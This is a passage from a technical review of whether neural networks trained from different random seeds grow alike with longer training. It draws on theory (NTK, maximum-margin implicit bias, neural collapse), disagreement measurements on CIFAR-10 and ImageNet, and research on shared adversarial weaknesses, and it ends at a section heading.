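where η is the step size and Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. In the infinite-width limit, Θ depends on the architecture and the data but not on the seed. As long as all its eigenvalues are positive, the gap on the training inputs vanishes. At any other input x, the gap is

g_x(t) = g_x(0) − Θ_x · Θ⁻¹ · (I − exp(−ηΘt)) · g_train(0)

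where Θ_x is the kernel between x and the training inputs. Training corrects the gap at x only to the extent that x resembles the training inputs. Suppose there is one training input, the factor Θ_x · Θ⁻¹ is 0.8 and both gaps start at 1. The gap at x falls to 0.2 and stays there. If the gap at x had started at 0.1 instead, it would have ended at −0.7, so long training would have made the two networks less alike at that input.

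Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on only 128 examples, and the spread between seeds agreed well with the theory's prediction. For a network of fixed width, the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the dataset grows. It can also fail late in training under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because some outputs keep growing. The theory therefore applies to deep networks but is least reliable for long runs on large datasets. It also gives no reason to expect the members' weights to converge, since it assumes they barely change from their initial values.

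### Cross-entropy and the widest margin

With cross-entropy, the influence of the seed can fade even in directions orthogonal to every training input. The two-class version is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is y · w·x, as before. If some linear model classifies every training example correctly, the data are separable, and lengthening that model's weight vector always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. The weights therefore keep growing during training, but the predicted class depends only on their direction.

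Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the same limit from any starting point. The limit is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, treats this as perhaps the simplest classification example of implicit bias, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training algorithm and not from the loss. In formula form, the weights after t steps are

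w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and, for almost every dataset, ρ stays bounded. An example's influence on the weights falls exponentially with its margin. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary still matter, and they are the same for every seed. The initial weights leave a trace in ρ, but the growing first term eventually outweighs it.

The weight vectors of different runs align very slowly. If ŵ has length 1 and each of two runs has a leftover ρ of length 10, at right angles to ŵ and to the other run's leftover, the cosine between the two weight vectors is (log t)² / ((log t)² + 100). It is 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.54 after 49,000, about the length of Summers and Dinneen's runs. Reaching 0.82 would take about 2.4 billion steps (49,000²).

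The choice of training method can change both the speed and the result. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) showed that for linear models with exponential loss, taking larger steps to compensate for the shrinking gradient can speed up convergence from a rate of 1/log t to log t/√t. They extended the result to linear networks of any depth, but it fails for losses whose tails are too heavy. In an example from Soudry and colleagues, Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, still had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. Soudry and colleagues also cite later work on AdaGrad, a related optimiser whose final direction can depend on the starting point.

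Soudry and colleagues also trained a non-linear network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while its validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. This is consistent with a slow drift that continues long after the network has fitted its training data. But a single run can't show whether networks trained from different seeds drift towards each other.

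Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied non-linear networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. Networks of ReLU layers have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), and L is then the number of layers. Once such a network has fitted the training data, a smoothed version of its margin, divided by the length of the weight vector raised to the power L, never decreases as training continues. Any direction that the weights approach is a stationary point of the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

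A linear model has only one such point, so every seed leads there. A deep network may have many, and some may have smaller margins than others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a run reaches the largest margin or that runs from two seeds approach the same point. It doesn't even guarantee that the direction settles, since Lyu and Li constructed a smooth function with the same scaling property on which the direction circles forever.

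The seed's effect can persist throughout training, as it does in the very small network f(x) = a²x₁ + b²x₂ with a single training example x = (1, 1) and label 1. Gradient flow changes a and b at rates proportional to their current values, so the ratio between them stays constant. The input gradient therefore keeps the direction (4, 1) in a run that starts at a = 2 and b = 1, and (1, 4) in one that starts at a = 1 and b = 2. The cosine between the two gradients stays at 8/17, or about 0.47. Both runs reach the largest possible margin for the length of their parameter vectors. If an ordinary linear model were trained on the same example with logistic loss, its weights would turn towards the direction (1, 1) from any starting point.

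Lyu and Li's experiments also found that longer training noticeably increased how far an input must move before the network's answer changes, for both training and test inputs. If this holds more widely, long training could make each ensemble member more robust while making the members more alike.

### Simple functions first

Networks from different seeds may also be alike because they learn easy patterns in roughly the same order. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that in the first phase of training, a linear classifier explains most of the network's performance, until the network performs as well as the linear classifier. The network keeps what it learned in this phase as it learns more complex functions. Networks from every seed should learn the same linear classifier first if one is clearly the best, but which one they learn could depend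 on the initial weights if several are equally good.

Differently seeded networks learn the same simple part of the task early in training, but this doesn't show that long training makes them alike. There are usually many complex ways to fit the remaining examples, so the networks may differ more as training continues. *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) reports this pattern in three small networks, whose outputs followed almost the same path at first and separated late in training.

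Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) present stronger evidence of a common path in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They represented a network's predicted probabilities on all images as a single point and tracked it through training. Networks with different sizes, architectures, optimisers and initial weights all moved along the same low-dimensional surface. The architecture visibly affected the path, while the initial weights had very little effect.

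Two networks can still reach different points on a shared surface. Every successful classifier starts with similar probabilities for all classes and ends with high confidence in one class, usually the correct one. This shared change is large compared with the differences between finished networks, so it dominates any map of the whole training process. Ensemble members that disagree on a tenth of the test images can look very close on such a map, even though the ensemble depends on those disagreements.

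### Neural collapse

Some changes do happen late in training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training image classifiers after they had fitted all their training examples. The features (the values a network computes just before its last layer) of images from the same class shrank towards their mean. The class means moved equally far apart, so that the cosine between any two, measured from their common centre, was −1/(C − 1) for C classes, or −0.11 for ten. The last layer's weights lined up with the class means.

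Every fully collapsed network with C classes has this same geometry, apart from scale and rotation in feature space. The rotation doesn't affect the output, because the last layer's weights rotate with the features. So networks from different seeds become alike, but only in how they treat training images. One network may place a difficult test image of a cat near the mean for dogs while another places it near the mean for cats. Neural collapse also doesn't determine how quickly the features change when an attacker alters an image. Papyan and colleagues list better robustness among the benefits of this phase, which again suggests that late training can strengthen individual members.

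*Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2025) reports that in some experiments the members of an ensemble became almost identical after long training. The members were 100 last layers on top of one shared network, and the maximum-margin theorem may explain why they converged. If the shared features stop changing and are separable, all 100 layers are trained on the same linear problem, which has only one maximum-margin solution. Each member of a seed ensemble learns its own features, so this argument doesn't apply to seed ensembles.

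### Large models as averages

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2025), Kirsch argues that a large network behaves like an average over many smaller models inside it. Suppose each large network is the mean of k independent sub-models whose outputs have variance σ² around a common value. The variance between large networks is then σ²/k, so with k = 10 it is a tenth of the variance between sub-models. Consistent with this, Kirsch found that disagreement fell as networks became wider, and he recovered some of it by splitting large networks into diverse parts.

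The analysis by Lee and colleagues seems to contradict this, because its networks still differ between seeds at infinite width. The two results differ because they scale the sum of contributions differently. An average of n independent parts divides their sum by n, so its variance shrinks to zero as n grows. The networks of Lee and colleagues in effect divide by √n, so the variance at the start of training doesn't depend on the width. Which description fits a real network better may depend on its architecture and training.

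Kirsch's argument is about network size, not training time. It would support the claim about training length only if longer training made a network average over more sub-models or made its existing sub-models more alike. For seed ensembles, it mainly implies that ensembles of large networks have less diversity to lose.

### Separate basins and reordered neurons

The loss of a deep network is not convex, and in that case longer training can drive two runs apart. For a small gap, the least-squares equation becomes

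dΔ/dt ≈ −H · Δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures at the current weights. Directions with positive curvature shrink the gap, as before, but directions with negative curvature widen it. Consider a single weight w with the loss ¼(w² − 1)², which has low points at −1 and 1 and a hump between them. Two runs that start at −0.1 and 0.1 are 0.2 apart. At t = 1 they are 0.53 apart, and by t = 5 they have settled 2.0 apart, each at its own low point. Two runs that start at 0.5 and 1.5 both end up at 1. Whether training erases the initial difference therefore depends on whether the runs start in the same basin, the region from which training leads to a particular low point.

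Real networks have an enormous number of basins, partly because reordering the neurons in a layer gives a different point in weight space with the same function. A hidden layer of only 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. For example, if two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), their combined weight vector is (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the neurons changes it to (0, 1, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the original. Fort and colleagues found that weight vectors from different seeds were nearly at right angles, but because of this symmetry, the angle alone doesn't prove that the networks compute different functions.

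Basins may also be connected. Fort and colleagues note that earlier experiments found a region of high loss on the straight line between two trained networks, but also found curved paths along which the loss stays low. If training could drift along such paths, two networks might in principle meet even after starting in separate basins. But a network's predictions can change considerably along a path while the loss hardly changes. The gradient along the path is also close to zero, so it would do little to bring the networks together, even over long training.

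## Whether networks from different seeds grow alike: the measurements

As training lengthens, networks from different seeds become more alike in accuracy, but there is little sign that they converge on the same mistakes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that two CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on about 8.5% of test images after short runs and 5.2% after 128 epochs. Summers and Dinneen found disagreement of 11.4% after 50 epochs and 11.2% after 2,000. These results need not conflict, because the studies covered different stretches of training and networks that make fewer mistakes have fewer opportunities to disagree.

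### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Networks from different seeds converge most clearly in accuracy, and almost all of that convergence comes early. In Jordan's main experiment, the standard deviation of test accuracy fell from 0.56 percentage points at 4 epochs to 0.19 at 16, and then only to 0.15 at 64. In a second training program, with 4,000 runs per setting, it was 1.33 points at 1 epoch, 0.45 at 4 and 0.16 at 64.

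Even equally good networks would score slightly differently on 10,000 test images, because each would be lucky on some and unlucky on others. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i, and n the number of images. If a network's errors on different images are unrelated, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

σ = (1/n) · √( Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) )

For the 64-epoch networks this gives 0.145 points, almost exactly what Jordan observed. For the 4-epoch networks it gives 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56, so those networks really differed in quality. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the standard deviation would be 0.52 points after 4 epochs and 0.033 after 64.

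The formula can also be used to calculate how often two networks differ in whether they classify an image correctly. The chance that one run gets image i right and another gets it wrong is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and the average of this over the test set is 2nσ². This average fell by a little more than half, from 9.7% of images after 4 epochs to 4.2% after 64, while real differences in accuracy shrank by a factor of about 16.

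After 64 epochs, each network misclassified about 5.6% of the images. Two of them both misclassified roughly 3.5% of the images, and each got a further 2.1% wrong that the other got right. An ensemble can correct only mistakes that its members don't share, so the variation in accuracy between networks is a poor guide to how much an ensemble can gain.

### Why disagreement follows the error rate

Raw disagreement should fall as networks improve, even if their remaining mistakes stay as varied. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues published the stronger result that, under one condition, two networks disagree exactly as often as a single network is wrong. Jordan gives a short proof of it.

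The condition is class-wise calibration, and it concerns a large collection of runs. Among the images that 70% of runs label "cat", 70% must really be cats, and the same must hold for every class and every percentage. Take a group of images that 70% of runs label "cat" and 30% label "dog", and suppose that 70% of the images are cats and the rest dogs. A randomly chosen run is wrong on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of them. Two randomly chosen runs give different labels with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 42%. With more classes, both quantities equal the average over all images of

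Σ q_c(1 − q_c)

where q_c is the share of runs that choose class c.

If the condition held at every training length, normalised disagreement (disagreement divided by the error rate) would always be 1. Networks that converged on the same mistakes would violate the condition, because their disagreement would fall below the error rate. For example, if every run labelled the same dogs as cats, the runs would all be wrong on those images but would not disagree.

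Figures from Summers and Dinneen allow a check on finished networks. ImageNet, in the third row, is a large collection of photographs that researchers usually divide into 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and network | Error rate | Disagreement | Normalised disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 10.0% | 10.7% | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 5.1% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 28.1% | 20.7% | 0.74 |
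| MNIST, small network | 0.86% | 0.56% | 0.65 |

On CIFAR-10 the two rates nearly match. On ImageNet and MNIST, networks from different seeds share more of their mistakes than calibration would imply. These differences are between tasks, so they don't show that training length had any effect.

The disagreement Jordan measured fell by roughly two fifths, from about 8.5% to 5.2%. If the error rate fell by the same proportion, normalised disagreement did not change. Jordan gives no error rates for these runs, so the drop alone does not show that the networks converged.

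### Runs of 50 to 2,000 epochs

Summers and Dinneen wanted repeated runs to vary less, so they tested whether longer training would help. They trained 100 copies of their 14-layer network for 500 epochs and 20 for each of the other lengths, varying all sources of randomness.

| Epochs | Disagreement | Correlation of outputs | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.4% | 0.922 | 1.54 points |
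| 100 | 10.8% | 0.909 | 1.71 points |
| 250 | 10.7% | 0.889 | 1.78 points |
| 500 | 10.7% | 0.871 | 1.82 points |
| 2,000 | 11.2% | 0.828 | 2.08 points |

The remedy failed. Disagreement fell slightly and then rose again, while the other two measures showed a steady increase in diversity. The accuracy gain from averaging is probably the most relevant of the three measures for an ensemble, because averaging two identical networks does not improve accuracy.

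Normalising the disagreement strengthens the case against convergence. Average accuracy differed by up to about two percentage points between training lengths. If the 50-epoch networks were the weakest, with 88% accuracy against 90% after 500 epochs, normalised disagreement would have risen from 0.95 to 1.07. Disagreement as a share of that between two networks with unrelated predictions would have risen from 51% to 57%. Both rises are small and depend on the assumed 88%, but if long training made members more alike, both measures should have fallen.

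The falling correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. It compares the two networks' scores for all ten classes on every image, so it also reflects changes in how they rank classes that neither would choose. When Summers and Dinneen made the network wider instead of training it for longer, the correlation mostly fell too, even though the networks disagreed on far fewer images.

The result also held in another set of experiments, with 100 runs at each training length, where the largest step size was a quarter of the usual value and only the initial weights varied. Between 500 and 2,000 epochs, disagreement went from 11.7% to 11.6%, and the gain from averaging two networks rose from 2.13 to 2.18 points. A small language model trained on newspaper text behaved similarly. Two copies disagreed about the next word in 17.4% of cases after 500 epochs and 17.6% after 1,000.

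These experiments are the best direct evidence on long training, but they cover only one small image classifier and one small language model. The shortest image runs lasted 50 epochs, by which time the classifier was within about two points of its best accuracy. Jordan's comparison starts much earlier, when errors are still falling fast. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with raw disagreement falling as the networks learn the task and then leveling off. If so, stopping at 50 epochs instead of 500 should add little disagreement. Stopping after a handful of epochs would add more, but the networks would also make many more errors.

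### Small differences that training amplifies

After long training, two runs that differ only by a tiny change to one initial weight disagree almost as much as two runs with different seeds. If long training erased the effect of the seed, it should erase the effect of this smaller change too. Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and trained the altered network with the same randomness as the original. After short runs, such pairs disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with 8.5% for pairs with different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%.

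After a short run, a slightly perturbed copy of a network still resembles the original somewhat more than a network trained from a different seed does, but after a long run this extra resemblance is almost gone. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the one-bit change likewise led to 10.6% disagreement, almost as much as completely different seeds did. So the training process seems to determine the ordinary level of disagreement, and runs reach it from almost any initial difference.

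Jordan found that the earlier a nudge came, the more the final networks disagreed. Kwok and colleagues likewise found in *The Butterfly Effect* that a nudge has much less effect once training is even slightly under way. An ensemble made by copying one partly trained network and nudging the copies would therefore be less diverse than one trained from separate seeds.

Fort and colleagues also found that separately trained networks remain distinct. They used three architectures on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and trained the largest for 200 epochs. They compared independent runs with variants of a single trained network, made, for example, by adding random noise to its weights. At similar accuracy, the independent networks differed more in their predictions, even when the differences were divided by the error rate. This gap was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful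 networks. The experiment shows that considerable diversity remains after ordinary training, but it didn't compare training lengths, so it doesn't show whether the networks were more diverse earlier.

### Finished short runs and early checkpoints

A short run differs from an early checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved part-way through a longer run. Training usually starts with large steps and reduces them as the run goes on. Jordan lowered the step size to zero by the end of every run, whatever its length. The schedule that Summers and Dinneen used normally does the same, so their 50-epoch networks had finished training. Early stopping often keeps a checkpoint from a point when the steps may still be large and the network has not settled.

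Early checkpoints can differ widely in quality. In Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment, the accuracy gap between the two runs grew from 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch to more than 10 after the third, and was 0.12 at the end of training. They also followed 100 runs of a simpler network with one hidden layer, again with one-bit differences. The spread in test loss across these runs grew quickly in the first few epochs and shrank only much later, as the weights approached their final values.

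Runs with one-bit differences end up disagreeing on about a tenth of the images, even though they reach the same level of performance. Their accuracy and loss separate and then converge, so these measures alone would suggest that the runs had come back together. Checkpoints from the first few epochs would make a poor ensemble if some members happened to be far worse than others.

The evidence is less clear on how disagreement changes from one checkpoint to the next. Fort and colleagues mapped the predictions of checkpoints from three runs in two dimensions, and each run formed its own cluster, well away from the other two. The mapping method, t-SNE, keeps similar points close together but distorts larger distances, so the map can't show whether the gaps between runs widened or narrowed. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiments, the runs separated only late in training. That would make early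 stopping counterproductive for an ensemble of checkpoints, although three small networks are weak evidence about large ones.

In Fort and colleagues' map, checkpoints from the same run made largely similar predictions, so a network stopped somewhat early mostly resembles the network it would have become. Stopping an ensemble member early is therefore a much smaller change to it than replacing it with one from another seed.

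### Reports of collapse

Some studies report that the members of an ensemble become nearly identical. Gillis and colleagues report this most directly, for their ensembles of last layers. To measure diversity, they computed the variance of the members' probabilities for each image and class, then averaged these variances. On CIFAR-10, where they trained for 250 or 350 epochs, diversity started high, declined during training and ended near zero. This did not happen in all of their experiments.

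Networks can score low on this measure and still disagree. Two fully confident networks that choose different classes on 10.7% of images have an average variance of only about 0.005, because the variance is zero for most images and most classes. But Gillis and colleagues had a second sign of collapse. Their method of estimating uncertainty has a setting that controls how strongly disagreement between members counts, and changing it had no effect in the collapsed ensemble, apparently because the members no longer disagreed.

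The collapse is probably real, but these members shared every layer except the last. Separate networks learn their own features, and in Summers and Dinneen's experiments they did not collapse even after 2,000 epochs.

Gillis and colleagues say that others had briefly noted such a collapse before, and they cite four works. Two of these are Kirsch's paper on large models and the study of neural collapse by Papyan, Han and Donoho. Neither shows that separately trained networks agree more as training continues.

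*NeuroTrails* (2025) describes another design in which the members share their early layers and then split into separate heads. Training repeatedly removes weak connections and grows new ones. In the main CIFAR-100 experiment (100 classes), four blocks of layers were shared and eight were separate. *NeuroTrails* states that the heads of TreeNet, an older design with shared early layers, often don't become different enough.

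Sharing layers did little harm to clean accuracy. Three fully separate networks reached 83.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.2% for three TreeNet heads and 83.8% for three NeuroTrails heads. But the heads' diversity depends on where the network splits and on how the connections change during training. Either could cause the heads' diversity to change over time, so the same change can't be assumed to occur in separate networks.

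The strongest case of ensemble members that share no layers but are still nearly identical comes from graph networks, which process data such as molecules or road maps. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of independently initialised graph networks, mostly with five members, on eight datasets. They report that the members consistently made very similar predictions.

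The benefit of an ensemble was measured as the factor by which it raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with a single network. In a typical image-classification study, this factor is about 1.2. For graph classification, it was below 1.01. On CiteSeer, a dataset of scientific articles, accuracy rose from 71.0% with one network to 71.1% with five. For tasks that predict a number, the factor was typically about 1.05 and at most about 1.14. Ensembles of ten networks gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

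Vieira and colleagues attribute the similarity to message passing, in which each layer of a graph network combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. Repeating this makes neighbouring nodes more alike, and their theory shows that it also limits how far the members' predictions can vary. The effect should be weaker where neighbours tend to differ, as they did in the dataset with the largest benefit, though that benefit varied a great deal between repetitions.

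So different seeds do not guarantee different predictions, even when the networks share only their architecture and data. The proposed cause is the architecture, not the length of training, so stopping early would not remove the smoothing. Image classifiers have no message passing, so there is no particular reason to expect the same problem in them.

### Larger networks

Size affects disagreement much more than training length does, at least in the range that Summers and Dinneen tested. They trained versions of their 14-layer network at widths from an eighth to eight times the usual width.

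| Width relative to the standard network | Disagreement | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 40.8% | 2.04 points |
| 1/2 | 15.8% | 2.21 points |
| 1 | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| 2 | 7.1% | 1.19 points |
| 8 | 3.8% | 0.53 points |

Part of this fall must come from accuracy, since wider networks usually make fewer mistakes, and Summers and Dinneen say they can't separate the two effects. Comparing networks of different depths provides a partial check. Going from 14 to 18 layers cut raw disagreement from 10.7% to 4.8%, but normalised disagreement fell only from 1.07 to 0.94, so most of the apparent convergence in that comparison came from improved accuracy.

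Averaging two of the widest networks gained less than a third as much as averaging two of the standard width, while forty times as much training slightly increased the gain. Comparing a small network trained briefly with a large one trained for a long time would mix these opposite effects, and could easily lead readers to attribute an effect of size to training time.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The measurements above all use test images that resemble the training images, and networks can match closely on those while still differing on others. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs each and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several kinds of image. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was more than seven times as large, 0.257 points, on sketches of the same objects, and about 0.18 points on two other collections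 of unusual images.

These figures again describe accuracy, not individual answers, but Fort and colleagues found a related pattern in predictions. They gave CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The predictions of independent networks diverged by 0.384 on average, compared with 0.153 for checkpoints of a single run. As images became more corrupted, for instance by noise or blur, the predictions of independent networks also diverged more relative to those of variants of a single network. Adversarial examples are a different kind of unusual input, because an attacker chooses them to exploit a weakness, and networks that respond differently to sketches or noise can still share a weakness.

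## When networks come to share adversarial weaknesses

Networks trained from different seeds share many of their adversarial weaknesses, apparently because they learn the same fragile patterns from the same data. Some of this sharing can appear after a single training step, before the networks classify anything better than chance. In ordinary training, attacks transfer best from surrogates stopped well before the end. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that long training makes networks' weaknesses alike, but a network can be a good surrogate without being similar to the other members of an ensemble.

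### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that help to classify images but that a small change can reverse. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) restate this account and repeat its main experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

A feature in this sense is a function φ that gives an image a score for each class. It is useful if its score for the correct class y is high on average:

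E[ φ_y(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if the score stays high after the most harmful change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min_δ φ_y(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it misleading with small changes to the image. Suppose that in pictures of cats, a faint pattern makes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image 0.01 higher or lower than in other pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. People would not see the pattern, but a network that adds the values it raises and subtracts the values it lowers gets a total about 31 higher for cats. If the values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total has a standard deviation of about 11, so the pattern predicts cats well. An attacker with a max-norm budget of 8/255 can move the total by 96, about three times the difference between cats and other pictures.

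Any network trained on such images would lower its loss by using the pattern, whatever its seed. A perturbation that reverses the pattern should then fool all these networks, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training on adversarial examples with labels that look wrong to a person. They altered each training image so that an existing network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then used that class as the label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "ship", with only the small perturbation connecting it to ships. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a new network trained on these images classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the label was always the next class in the list, so the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label. The new network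 still reached 33.4%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that occur in real images and that a second network can learn.

### Weaknesses that belong to one seed

Some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran showed this in 2019 with an attack that fools one network while keeping an ensemble of identically trained networks on the original answer. It searches for an input x that minimises

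L(f₀(x), target class) + L(f̄(x), original class)

where f₀ is the attacked network and f̄ is the average of the others. Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on examples of this kind, again with the attacker's labels, and got 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy in the two versions of the experiment. They call such examples adversarial bugs, because they exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights.

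These bugs are also unstable. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to both kinds of adversarial example, each made with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Ordinary ones kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. The bugs kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the original label 85.7% of the time.

An ordinary attack can exploit either kind of weakness, so Crawford and colleagues measured which kind it finds. They attacked one network with 100 steps of PGD and gave the resulting images to four more networks, trained in the same way from other seeds. For each successful example, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance between probability distributions to compute how far the average output of the four had moved. They then divided this by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the four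 networks' average output moved about as far as if the image had changed class, while a score near 0 means it barely moved. The table counts examples that scored below 0.1 as seed-specific.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Seed-specific share | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Seed-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
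| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With a tiny perturbation budget, most successful attacks on an ordinary network barely affect networks trained from other seeds, and a seed ensemble would probably correct the errors. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, almost no successful attacks are this seed-specific. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than non-robust features do, and that gradient attacks tend to exploit the features once the budget is large enough. Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs still exist at large budgets, but an attacker has to target them deliberately and has no reason to. On house-number photographs, the seed-specific share similarly fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

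Seed diversity looks more useful when the members are adversarially trained. At a perturbation size of 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on one such network barely changed the outputs of the other four. However, each attack targeted only one member, not all five at once.

In a further test, Crawford and colleagues used the gradients from the four networks to find the smallest perturbation that fooled the fifth. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.013 (about 3.3/255) for ordinary networks and 0.051 (13/255) for adversarially trained ones. On average, then, an attack using a few networks trained from other seeds could fool an ordinary network with less than half the usual perturbation budget.

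The measure assumes, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge, that networks from different seeds learn the same predictive features. It would therefore count a real feature that only one seed had picked up as a bug. This hardly matters for a defence, which depends only on whether the other members react. A more practical limitation is that a score above 0.1 doesn't mean the other networks change their answer, so the table shows which attacks an ensemble would almost certainly withstand, but not which would defeat it. All the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 200 epochs, so the experiments don't show whether the seed-specific share rises or falls during training.

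### Alignment after one training step

In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) found that networks can begin to share adversarial weaknesses before their accuracy improves. If networks share weaknesses because they have learned the same features, the sharing should begin only once they have learned something. In one experiment, two fully connected networks with different initial weights were trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Before training, the angle between the most damaging perturbations for the two networks averaged almost 90° over 100 test images. After one training step on a batch of 128 images, the average was below 40°. Both networks still had 50% accuracy, which is chance level with two classes. One began to improve at the third step and the other at the tenth.

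The two networks saw the images in different orders, so their alignment did not come simply from learning from the same batch. BenShmuel found similar alignment in convolutional networks and in a larger network that distinguished goldfish from white sharks.

BenShmuel traces the effect to the first layer. Each neuron in that layer has one weight per input value, so a training step changes its weights by a vector of 3,072 numbers. Two random vectors with that many entries are typically at about 89° to each other. After one step of plain gradient descent on different batches of 30 images, the update vectors of two networks were on average at 74° to 76°. Any single pair of updates is only weakly correlated, but a network's adversarial direction combines the weights of many neurons, so the part the updates have in common adds up.

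A network with one hidden layer shows how the seed can drop out. Let its output be

f(x) = Σ vⱼ · relu(wⱼ · x)

with label y = 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. At the start of training the outputs are close to zero, and a gradient step on the logistic loss changes the incoming weights of neuron j by about

Δwⱼ ≈ (η/2) · vⱼ · mean(yᵢxᵢ)

where the mean runs over the batch and leaves out images that don't activate the neuron. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active neurons, so the step shifts it by roughly

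(η/2) · Σ vⱼ² · mean(yᵢxᵢ)

The seed decides whether each vⱼ is positive or negative, but squaring vⱼ removes the sign. The gradient therefore moves along nearly the same line in every network, given by the sum of the batch's cat images minus the sum of its dog images. This happens even if the networks have learned nothing useful. The images' general brightness enters this difference with a plus sign if the batch contains more cats than dogs, and with a minus sign if it contains more dogs. That may be why some of BenShmuel's pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions.

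The size of the first step determines whether this common part outweighs the random initial weights. Most of BenShmuel's experiments used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. At the first step there is only one gradient to go by, so the division leaves just its sign:

θ₁ ≈ θ₀ − η · sign(∂L/∂θ)

With a step size η of 0.01, Adam's first step moves practically every weight by 0.01, however small its gradient. The weights of a neuron with 3,072 inputs are commonly initialised between −0.018 and 0.018, so this step can override much of the initialisation set by the seed. Plain gradient descent multiplies η by the gradient, which is usually far below 1, and BenShmuel found that the effect was smaller there and required a larger step size.

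A recorded angle of 40° can overstate the danger, because BenShmuel treated opposite directions as aligned and recorded an angle of 140° as 40°. When two networks' directions are opposed, an attack on one lowers the other's loss. The experiment therefore shows that the two directions quickly fall along a common line, but it doesn't show that attacks transfer. Even if attacks did transfer at this stage, that would mean little, because the networks are still guessing.

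BenShmuel suggests that early alignment may have lasting effects. Two pairs of networks learned to separate aeroplanes from cars, one pair with a step size of 0.01 and the other with 0.0001. Both pairs reached about the same accuracy, but the angles between the networks' adversarial directions remained very different from one pair to the other. Step size affects every step of training, not just the first, so early alignment need not be the cause. The result does show that step size can strongly influence how much two seeds have in common, even when accuracy is about the same.

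### Surrogates stopped early

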